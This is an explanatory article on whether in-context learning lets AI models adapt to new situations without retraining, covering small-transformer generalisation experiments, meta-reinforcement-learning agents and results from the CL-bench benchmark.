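# Whether in-context learning lets AI systems adapt to novel situations without retraining

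## What is in-context learning, and what counts as adapting to something new?

In-context learning is a change in an AI model's behavior caused by the material it is given, with no change to the model itself. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a user gives it a few worked examples of a task that probably wasn't in its training data, it will often get the next one right. Another user who then starts a new conversation gets the model exactly as it was before the examples. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, the paper in which OpenAI presented its model GPT-3.

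In-context learning is the main way a leading commercial model can learn anything once it is in use. How well the model copes with a tool, rule or workplace that did not exist when it was trained therefore depends on how much it can learn this way.

### Training, and why it stops

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Each weight controls how strongly one small unit of the network influences another. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Individual weights look like -0.180 or 0.191, two values from Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, and even a specialist would struggle to tell from a list of them what the model was for.

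At the start of training, the model's weights are random, and so is its output. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens this way, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. This text includes many examples of tasks, such as translations, sums, and questions with answers, and the model gets better at those too. A model's pretraining distribution is the range of data and tasks in its training, with their relative frequencies. Developers usually add further rounds of training, for instance on people's ratings of the model's answers, before they stop.

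From then on the weights stay fixed, and the model takes in text and outputs predictions without changing them. Telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change them either, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out. There are decent reasons to keep the weights fixed. A network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt, because hostile users could teach it racism and well-meaning ones would gradually wear away its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi worries that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing afterwards.

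Retraining means any change to the weights after deployment, from a full new training run to fine-tuning, a short round of training on a small set of new data. Weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but researchers are testing alternatives. In October 2026 Google Research described a "sleep" phase in which a model stops taking input and moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats this as research that may or may not be released. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own. The best edit raised the model's score on maths problems by 6.6 percentage points, but nobody had independently replicated the result by late November. Both methods count as retraining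 because they change the weights, even if humans are barely involved.

### What the context holds

The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, documents, examples, images, notes, and its own earlier actions and their results. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, available in early 2026, can hold a million tokens.

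Most of the text in a model's context is not instructions. In *Context engineering* (2026), Isabella He of Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 read and compare eight long review documents on ageing research. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it carried out the task in many steps, using tools such as file search. By the end, the context had grown to 335,279 tokens, of which the documents took up 96% and the user's request about 0.1%. The same guide describes "context rot", the finding that a model recalls details less accurately as its context gets longer.

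Definitions of in-context learning vary in breadth. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, defines it narrowly, as a frozen model performing a new task from a prompt (the text a user supplies) that contains a few pairs of inputs and outputs. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term more broadly for a model's ability to adapt to and learn from any given context. The broad definition is more useful for deployed systems, which seldom receive neat pairs of examples. A manual, an error message or the record of a failed attempt can also change what a model does next.

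### A rule from four cases

Suppose a prompt has four lines (kettle, red; pepper, red; ladle, blue; salt, blue), followed by a fifth with only the word "funnel". A model that continues with "red" has behaved as if it knew an unstated rule, that words with a double letter go with red. The rule was invented for this example, so the model could not have looked it up. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the four example lines link "funnel" to a colour.

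But four cases never fully determine a rule. Red could just as well be for words of six letters or more, since funnel would still be red. The two rules give different answers for spoon, and the model's answer depends on which kind of rule its training made it more likely to follow.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a test in which the prompts contained an invented operator, written a(?)b, whose hidden rule was a + b + 1. Without any examples, the model replied that it needed the rule. With a few, it answered as if the operator meant ordinary addition, and it shifted to the new rule only when given more examples (the prompts contained up to eight).

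Brown and colleagues had worked on a larger scale in 2020. They inserted random punctuation marks or spaces between the letters of common words and asked GPT-3 to restore the original, so that "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should come back as "succession". GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with a hundred. On words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% however many examples it had. Backwards words look no harder to a person, which is a reason not to rely on human experience to predict where in-context learning will work.

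### Ways for a situation to be new

Suppose a warehouse uses the colour rule and has just put a model in charge of sorting. The model can get the rule in several ways, which place very different demands on it.

Someone may state the new rule outright. The model then has to read the rule and apply it consistently, sometimes against strong habits from training, as when one company's refund policy differs from every other company's. Learning an invented word from its definition is a mild case. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and the model wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed" at each other before going out for ice cream. The test was informal, and the model had first seen sample sentences for other made-up words.

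If nobody states the rule and the model sees only items already sorted into bins, it has to infer the rule from those items. The danger now is that it infers a wrong rule that happens to fit every item so far.

The task is harder when the model has no sorted items to look at. For example, it might face a machine with two unmarked levers and a light that sometimes comes on. It gets evidence only by trying actions, some of which may break something, so it has to choose informative ones, keep track of what happened, and work out what counts as success.

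A warehouse might also swap the colours without notice, so that everything the model has learned about them is no longer true. Researchers call this concept drift. The old examples are still in the context and pull the model's answers towards the old rule, so experience that would help in a stable warehouse can do harm in this one.

Success at one of these does not establish success at another. A model that infers a rule from four well-chosen cases may not be able to choose good cases itself, and a model that explores well may still fail to revise what it found. Performance can differ even within a single task. On the symbol test, GPT-3 scored 8% when it had only the description and 67% when it also had examples. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, and a model later trained to follow instructions might close much of the gap. Testers still have to measure that gap, and a benchmark that covers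 only one kind of novelty will miss it.

Situations also differ in how much of them is new. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes three tests for a robot arm, all with the same objects and movements. In the easiest, the robot only has to learn from an example which of two familiar bins to use. In a harder one, it has to combine constraints that it knows separately. In the hardest, it has to work out which slot goes with each size of object, a type of mapping that was not in its training.

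That last test is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from outside the range of data or tasks in training. Researchers can define that range exactly in small experiments. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple mathematical functions from one region of the possible functions, then tested them on functions from outside it. Nobody can define the range of a large commercial model's training data that exactly. Brown and colleagues thought their scrambled words were unlikely to appear in GPT-3's training text but could not confirm it. They did search for their arithmetic problems and found 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the data, too few to explain the scores. They also admitted that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training set. For large models, then, calling a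 task "novel" is usually a judgement, and it is worth asking what evidence supports it.

### Keeping the lesson afterwards

A model that has worked out the colour rule can use it for the rest of the session, but loses it when the session ends and the context is cleared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to long-term memory loss. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes models that companies must guide repeatedly, as though they were new employees. The article profiles a startup that sells a remedy, but the problem it describes follows directly from fixed weights. A test of whether a model can adapt within a session therefore doesn't show whether it can keep what it learned for the next one.

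Whether a model can keep using what it learned in context depends largely on the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its context. When the model outputs a command to open a file or press a button in a game, the harness executes the command and adds the result to the context. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise the score without changing the model's weights.

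The usual way to carry a lesson over is to have the model write notes, which the harness stores outside the context and brings back in later. This is still in-context learning, because the notes affect the model only when it reads them. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on AI memory, calls such text the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge, and adds that good notes are not enough if a model uses them badly.

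Taking good notes is also hard. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian news report of 8 November, describes Anthropic's tests with the video game Pokémon Red. After about ten thousand steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had filled more than four hundred files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, had ten files with a little over forty thousand characters and four badges. The two models differ in much besides their note-taking, so the difference in badges can't be attributed to tidier files alone. A second episode shows more clearly that a false note does lasting damage, because later sessions treat it as fact. A model had recorded a building's position wrongly, and each time it left the building it got lost and ran into the same obstacle. After an offline review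 compared the notes with the original log and corrected the error, the model reached the next town.

Compaction deals with a different problem, a context that fills up before the work is done. The harness has the model summarise everything so far, and the summary replaces the original. In a second run of the ageing-research task, with compaction switched on, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced all the earlier material. Isabella He then searched the summary for six details. It contained all three main facts, including the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The result illustrates a risk for a system that is meant to learn on the job, which is that the summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which of them will matter. It doesn't measure the size of that risk, since the test covered only six details from one run and the guide included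 the table figures because they were likely to be lost.

### Does the model learn the task or recognise it?

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when examples help. One view, which has a Bayesian formulation, is that the examples only let the model select a task it already knows from training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and contrasts it with task learning, in which the model acquires a new mapping from the examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues argued for the learning view in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) and described the process as implicit fine-tuning, with the examples affecting the model's computation much as a small round of training would.

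Someone deciding whether a model can handle an unfamiliar job doesn't need to settle whether it learns the task from context or recognises one from training. Brown and colleagues left that question open. They suspected that the answer varies from task to task, and measured how accuracy changed as they added examples. The practical question is likewise whether performance on unfamiliar tasks rises with context, and by how much. Over a long stretch of work, answering it means comparing a system with its past experience in context to the same system starting fresh. The tasks need to be unfamiliar because a rise on familiar ones can mislead. The robot survey notes that in some language tests, examples help even when their labels are wrong, presumably because they show the model what kind of task it faces. With the invented colour rule, wrong labels would teach the wrong rule.

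## How far beyond its training tasks does in-context learning reach in controlled experiments?

Researchers can be certain which tasks are new to a model only if they control its training, so they train small models from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. They use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and feed them numbers instead of text. A typical prompt contains pairs (x, y) from one hidden function, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict the matching y. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

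The researchers choose the functions the model trains on, so they can test it on functions that differ from those by a known amount. For simple functions, they can also calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model's predictions against it.

### The Bayesian account, with two slopes

The view that examples only help a model select a task it already knows has an exact form:

p(y | x, C) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | C)

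Here C is the context (the examples so far), x is the new input, and t runs over all the tasks the learner considers possible. The term p(y | x, t) is the prediction the learner would make if it knew the task was t, and p(t | C) is the probability that the task is t, given the examples. The final prediction is the average of the predictions for each task, weighted by these probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities by multiplying each task's prior weight p(t), which reflects how common the task was in training, by how well the task explains the examples, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

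If a strictly Bayesian learner gives a task a prior weight of zero, no number of examples can raise that weight, because each update multiplies it and zero times anything is zero.

Suppose the true rule is y = 3x, but a learner has been trained only on lines with slope 1 or slope 2, in equal numbers. It is given nine points, all at x = 1 and y = 3, and assumes that y has random noise with a variance of 1. Slope 1 misses each point by 2 and slope 2 misses by 1, so the nine points together make slope 2 about 700,000 times as likely as slope 1. The learner therefore assigns nearly all its probability to slope 2 and predicts 20 at x = 10, where the true value is 30. Ninety more points like these would increase the probability of slope 2 but leave the prediction at 20.

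A learner with a normal prior over slopes (mean 0, variance 1) allows any slope. Its best estimate from the same nine points is 27/(9 + 1) = 2.7, so it predicts 27. The extra 1 in the denominator comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards zero. Its effect shrinks as points accumulate, and after 99 points the estimate is 2.97.

The any-slope learner is less accurate when the true slope is one of the two that the two-slope learner allows for. If the nine points had been at y = 2, the two-slope learner would have predicted 19.9 at x = 10 and the any-slope learner only 18, when the correct value is 20. A narrow prior helps when it covers the new task, and training on a narrow range of tasks favors such a prior.

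### Choosing among familiar functions

An early experiment at Google DeepMind produced a model close to the two-slope learner. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on a mixture of two types of linear function. Each function had 20 inputs. In half of the prompts all 20 affected the output, and in the other half only two did. After 16 examples, the model predicted each type about as well as a model trained on that type alone, so having to choose between the types barely reduced its accuracy. Models trained on a single type did poorly on the other, even though both types are linear.

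The same researchers then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves, and it could continue either one. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of the two dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. Similarly, the model handled waves with fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

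These results date from 2023 and come from very small models. The failure on sums may also be due more to the training than to transformers themselves, since a model trained on lines and waves only separately sees no examples of functions being combined. Yadlowsky and colleagues similarly concluded that broad coverage of the space of functions is critical.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how varied the training tasks must be for in-context learning to extend to new ones. They drew a fixed set of linear functions with eight inputs, trained a transformer on that set only, and tested it on new functions. They compared its predictions with those calculated by larger versions of the two learners above. One gives weight only to functions in the training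 set. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is the best possible when the function could be any drawn from the underlying normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched a learner limited to those functions, performing excellently on them and poorly on new ones. As the number of functions grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below this threshold, more prompts per function tied the model more closely to its training set, while above it, more prompts from the same functions made the model better at new ones. In a smaller model trained on too few functions, the predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away as training continued.

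This is odd, because the model would do better on its training problem by sticking to the training set. Above the threshold, the transformer loses a little accuracy on its training functions and gains a general ability that training didn't directly reward. Raventós and colleagues tested whether it was simply blurring together functions it couldn't keep apart. They calculated predictions from a blurred training set, with the blur tuned to work best on new functions, and the transformer still did better.

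The threshold also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible functions grew exponentially. So a model can learn a space of tasks after seeing far fewer than all of them. The individual functions tested in this experiment were new to the model, but they came from the same distribution as the training functions.

### Widening the range of training tasks

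Goddard and colleagues tested the harder kind of novelty in 2025. Their tasks were again linear functions with ten inputs, and they scaled each function's ten coefficients so that every task was a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. Nearby points are similar functions, and opposite points are functions with all their signs reversed. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, measured by the angle from the pole to the cap's edge, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it. The researchers trained twelve models on caps from 15° to 180°, gave each model 50 examples per prompt, and measured its error in narrow bands from the centre of the cap to the far side of the sphere.

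Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° learned a specialised solution that did well on unseen tasks inside the cap but worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the models were roughly equally accurate everywhere, including close to the opposite pole, some 55° beyond the edge of the 120° cap. With noise of variance 0.25 in the examples, this switch came at about 135°. It also came at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° and 135° in two versions of a nonlinear task. The number of layers (two, three or ten) did not affect where the switch happened.

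The angles overstate how far the models generalise. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. In the noisy case, generalising across the remaining 45° therefore means covering less than 1% of the possible tasks. Two other results are more impressive. With three inputs, a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, yet the switch still came near 120°. Models trained on 45° caps, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, had some success outside that range.

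A Bayesian learner whose prior is the cap could not have done this. It gives no weight to tasks outside the cap, so it can at best settle on the nearest task inside. The transformers did better on distant tasks because they had not become the ideal learner for their training data. As the slope example predicts, the specialised models were more accurate than ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line without a prior, on tasks inside their caps when they had few examples. The most specialised model, trained on a 15° cap, was less accurate than least squares when there were many examples.

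Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 on caps of every size. With too few tasks, a model memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks in a narrow cap, it generalised only inside the cap. It generalised everywhere when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. A developer who adds many near-copies of the same exercise should therefore not expect the model to cope with different exercises.

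The results on the sphere probably differ from the failures on lines plus waves because of what was new in each test. Every task on the sphere was a linear function of the same inputs, and only the coefficients left the training range, whereas a line plus a wave is a different kind of function. Transformers can also fail on new linear functions. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and others in which transformers failed on test functions at right angles to all the training functions. This evidence suggests that in-context learning extends more readily to new values within a familiar kind of function than to a new kind of function.

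### The price of preparing for rare tasks

A cap sharply separates the tasks it includes from those it excludes, but real training data more likely contains a few very common tasks and a long tail of rare ones. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Azizian and Hasan studied how the shape of that tail affects in-context learning. They compared normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are still rare but much less so.

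They proved an upper bound on a Bayesian learner's error after it sees T examples of a task t. The part of the bound that depends on training is proportional to log(1/p(t))/T, where p(t) is the task's prior weight, so a task with little prior weight takes longer to learn. For a task ten standard deviations from the mean, log(1/p(t)) is about 51 under a normal prior and about 10 under a heavy-tailed prior with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The learner with the normal prior would therefore need roughly five times as many examples to bring this part of the bound equally low. If p(t) is exactly zero, the error does not shrink to zero, however many examples the learner sees.

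A model trained on tasks from a heavy-tailed distribution needs more of them before its performance in training carries over to new tasks, because a sample from such a distribution represents the whole less reliably. Trained transformers behaved as the theory predicted. On linear functions, with unlimited training tasks, the model trained on normally distributed tasks did best when the test tasks were close to the training average, and the models trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best when the test tasks were far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage. Long-range dependence within a sequence also raised the number of tasks needed. Cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for one family of simulated time series with long memory, but barely changed it for a family with shorter memory.

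The proof about learning speed assumes that the model has become the ideal Bayesian learner for its training data, and Goddard and colleagues' models had not. The formula is still useful, because ridge regression is the ideal Bayesian learner under a prior that allows any function. A transformer that matches ridge regression therefore behaves as if its prior covered more than its training tasks. The experiments refute only the assumption that a model's effective prior always copies its training distribution. It is not yet known which prior would reproduce the results on the sphere.

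### Training a system to adapt

In the experiments so far, the models learned from examples that someone else chose. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to collect its own examples, and predicting text gives it little practice at that. Some researchers argue that imitation can never teach open-ended learning. The obvious remedy is to train models directly to adapt.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, adjusting its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. It usually treats each attempt as separate, but meta-reinforcement learning gives the model several attempts at the same task, keeps earlier attempts in its memory, and counts success across all of them. The model can then score higher overall by using its first attempt to learn how the task works. During testing the weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next comes from context.

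In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tested in-context learning on a very large scale with an agent called AdA. AdA, which is not a language model, sees a simulated 3D world in first person and moves objects to reach a goal, often without knowing all the rules. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The simulator can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion, from which a program kept picking tasks at the edge of its ability.

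The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from outside the training pool, and extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 tasks that people had designed by hand, its median score rose with practice about as steeply as that of human players, although the humans complained of lag. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in AdA's training world. Variety in training mattered here too, since agents of the same size scored lower when their pool held 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the main result resembles that of Raventós and colleagues more than that of Goddard and colleagues.

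A language model might need fewer training tasks than AdA, which started with no knowledge of the world outside its simulator, because it already knows a great deal. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared meta-reinforcement learning with standard reinforcement learning, using the same amount of training for each. Extra attempts raised the chance of at least one success more for the agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning.

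Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the skill carries over to other games. Their method, ORBIT, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model had three attempts at each puzzle, and its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded. They then tested it on 256 mazes and 256 rounds of Mastermind, where the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. These are the success rates on the third attempt:

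| Training on the five games | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The Mastermind results are more interesting because the game's similarity to Wordle doesn't fully explain them. The model with ordinary reinforcement learning had practised Wordle too, yet it ended up slightly worse at Mastermind than with no such training. Practice across several attempts evidently taught ORBIT something that separate attempts did not. In the mazes, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain, and the difference in exploration was also modest. After failing once, ORBIT reached an average of 4.69 new states on its second attempt, compared with 4.11 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.64 for the original model.

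A version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on the average of the two games. That comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because in the runs with different model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported whichever version from the first 100 training steps did best on its third attempts at the test games themselves. The test also allowed only three attempts and a context of 32,768 tokens. Qwen3 had almost certainly read about mazes and Mastermind, and its prompts stated the goal, which players of the games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 must discover. The result shows that training on five games can improve how a model learns from its own failures in two others. How far the improvement extends is unknown, and Lin and colleagues name more varied training games as the natural next step.

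### From small transformers to large models

None of the thresholds carries over to a commercial language model. Web text isn't divided into tasks, so nobody can count the tasks a model has trained on or measure in degrees how far apart they are. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to move one step closer to language by turning their numbers into tokens, but couldn't get the model to train properly.

These experiments can still refute some general claims, because a single counterexample is enough. Some of the small transformers solved functions well outside their training range, which refutes the claim that transformers can only retrieve tasks from training. AdA improved on hundreds of tasks but could not use a tool, so it isn't safe to assume that a model that adapts to many new tasks will adapt to the next one.

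Large models are trained so broadly that few ordinary workplace rules probably have a prior weight of exactly zero, so low weight is the more realistic problem. When a rule has low weight, the Bayesian account predicts that the model will start slowly and favour the nearest familiar rule. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, for example, the model at first treated an invented operator as ordinary addition. This result is consistent with the Bayesian account, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

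The small transformers had to output a number immediately, but a large model can write out its reasoning first. For example, it can propose a slope of 3 and check it against all nine points before it answers. In one maze, ORBIT wrote that it had gone up from the same spot before and failed, and went right instead. Experiments on immediate predictions may therefore underestimate what a model can do when it can reason before answering.

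The two-slope learner grows more confident with every point while its answer stays wrong, so a model's confidence is no evidence that it has found the right rule. Decent performance close to the examples isn't evidence either. The learner's wrong slope puts it off by 1 at x = 1, which is easy to mistake for noise, but by 10 at x = 10. When testing a deployed system, the informative cases are therefore the ones far from anything in the prompt.

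## Can models learn new facts and rules from a prompt and use them?

The small transformers had to infer every rule from examples. In a workplace, someone has often written the rule down in a policy, manual or set of safety instructions, and the model has to find the relevant passages and combine them.

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and Fudan University published CL-bench, a large test of this ability. They call the ability "context learning" and use "in-context learning" only for picking up a pattern from a few examples. Both are in-context learning under the broad definition. CL-bench is separate from Continual Learning Bench, which measures improvement over a sequence of tasks.

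### Material that models haven't read

Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks for CL-bench. A context might be the laws of a fictional country, the manual for a new product or a table of measurements. The average task comes with about 10,400 tokens of input and the longest with 65,000. Roughly half the tasks come in sequences, where a later task depends on the solution to an earlier one. The experts also wrote yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, for grading the answer to each task. There are 31,607 in all, an average of 16.6 per task. Each context, with its tasks and rubrics, took about 20 hours of expert work.

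The experts used three methods to keep the answers out of a model's training data. They invented material, such as a programming language with its own syntax, altered real material, such as a historical event or a mathematical definition, or chose material so specialised or recent that models had probably seen little of it. Invention is the most reliable method. Altered material is a harder test in one way, because a model that answers from memory will get it wrong. The third method is the weakest, since a niche document may still have been in the training text.

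To check that the contexts were necessary, Dou and colleagues removed them from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best of the models they tested, solved only 0.9% of them without the contexts. The model may still have known some of the material, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every rubric. A model that met each rubric from general knowledge with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, would solve only about 0.8% of tasks (0.75 to the power of 16.6, the average number of rubrics per task).

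### A drone delivery

One context is a software manual that lists the navigation, payload and safety commands for a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The model has to turn an operator's requests into strict pseudocode (step-by-step instructions written like a program) using only those commands. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a permitted alternative.

In one task, an operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator also demands that the model bypass the safety checks with a nonexistent command, force_launch_override().

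Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified that the manual had no such command and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out Safety_request_airspace(), which the manual requires for legal compliance, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met only two of the four rubrics, so it scored zero. Gemini had learned enough from the manual to detect the missing command, but it failed to assemble a complete plan from several parts of the document.

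### The scores of February 2026

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with their reasoning modes on, and averaged three runs. The models solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%. These are the percentages for five of the ten:

| Model | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Empirical discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
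| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

In the last category the ten models averaged 11.8%, about 6 percentage points below the others. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a law from data is harder for models than applying a stated one. Their breakdown only partly supports this. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both above their overall scores. The low average comes from observational data, where most models stayed below 12%, and from simulated environments, where most stayed below 11%. Working within a simulation whose rules are in the prompt isn't obviously inferring a law. The last category also has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens.

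Scores fell as contexts grew. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 scored highest at that length, with 16.2%. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer contexts come with different tasks, and experts who write longer documents may well set harder questions about them. Padding the same tasks with irrelevant pages would show the effect of length alone. Current models accept far more than 32,000 tokens, but that doesn't mean they use long inputs well. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that earlier long-context models sometimes failed to find even a single fact planted in a long text.

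Performance also depended on the kind of document. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, which mostly required finding an explicit provision and applying it. Most solved less than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. The models also did worse at giving legal advice on complicated situations, which requires judging whose evidence counts and which principle applies. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the gap between the two kinds of legal task was more than 25 percentage points.

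More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% at its low reasoning setting to 23.7% at its high setting. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained the most, with its reasoning version scoring 5.7 points higher than its ordinary one. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and did worse on some. Extra reasoning tended to help more when the context was long.

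### How the answers failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and an answer could count under more than one. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% to 66% involved misusing it. Models with higher scores tended to ignore context in a smaller share of their failures. The share was 55.3% for GPT-5.1 and 66.3% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.6, which had the second-lowest score. Misuse was about equally common among the failures of strong and weak models.

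Format errors appeared in 33% to 46% of failures. Some of these failures are weak evidence of a model's inability to learn. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to use an electron's recorded positions to work out the angle at which the electron had entered a magnetic field. It got the angle right but failed because it hadn't explained its assumption about the field's direction or given the units of the positions.

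Refusals made up at most 3.3% of any model's failures, and the models usually said that the prompt held too little information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) traced 17,502 of the benchmark's requirements to their sources. It found a basis in the task or context for 95.5% of them, and 71.6% were stated explicitly. Only 70, or 0.4%, could not be derived, and the rest came with too short a snippet to judge. Unfair rubrics therefore explain few of the failures. The same study tested twelve existing methods, which did only slightly better than putting the full context in the prompt.

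### Scores since February

All ten models date from 2025, so the February figures don't describe the best models of late 2026. Newer releases don't always score higher, though. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than the earlier GPT-5.1, partly because it broke constraints stated explicitly in the context.

Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists six systems from May 2026. All of them use GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, inside a harness called RLM. The basic version solved 14% of tasks, and a version with an added method called PEEK solved 26%. The 26% score is higher than GPT-5.1's in February, but the two may not be comparable. All six scores are even whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 50 tasks better than the full set of 1,899. On 50 tasks, the difference between 14% and 26% would be six tasks.

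Tencent reported "solid gains" in context learning for Hy3 preview, a model whose weights it released in April 2026. Tencent says it built CL-bench from its own business scenarios, so an independent test would be more convincing. Dou and colleagues finalised the benchmark only after the release of HY 2.0, the Tencent model they tested, but that precaution does not cover later models such as Hy3 preview.

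Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, the code page for the benchmark, links to the complete dataset on the public site Hugging Face, so the dataset could end up in the training data of later models. A fictional country's laws would not be new to a model trained on them. Testers can check for this by repeating the run without contexts for every new model. They should count the rubrics met as well as the tasks solved, because partial memory would barely change the share of tasks solved.

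The developers have also made a companion test with less orderly material. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes the test's 405 tasks, which draw on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. This material is closer to what a new employee has to learn from, since many workplaces have no complete, up-to-date manual.

### Does a score of 17% mean that models learn little?

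A task with 16 rubrics met and one missed scores the same as a blank page. Suppose that a model meets each rubric with a probability of 90%, and that success on one rubric has no effect on the others. Its chance of meeting all 16.6 is then

0.9¹⁶·⁶ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%, practically the February average. On the same assumption, GPT-5.1's 23.7% would correspond to meeting about 92% of rubrics. A model could thus learn nine tenths of what a task requires and still appear to fail at context learning.

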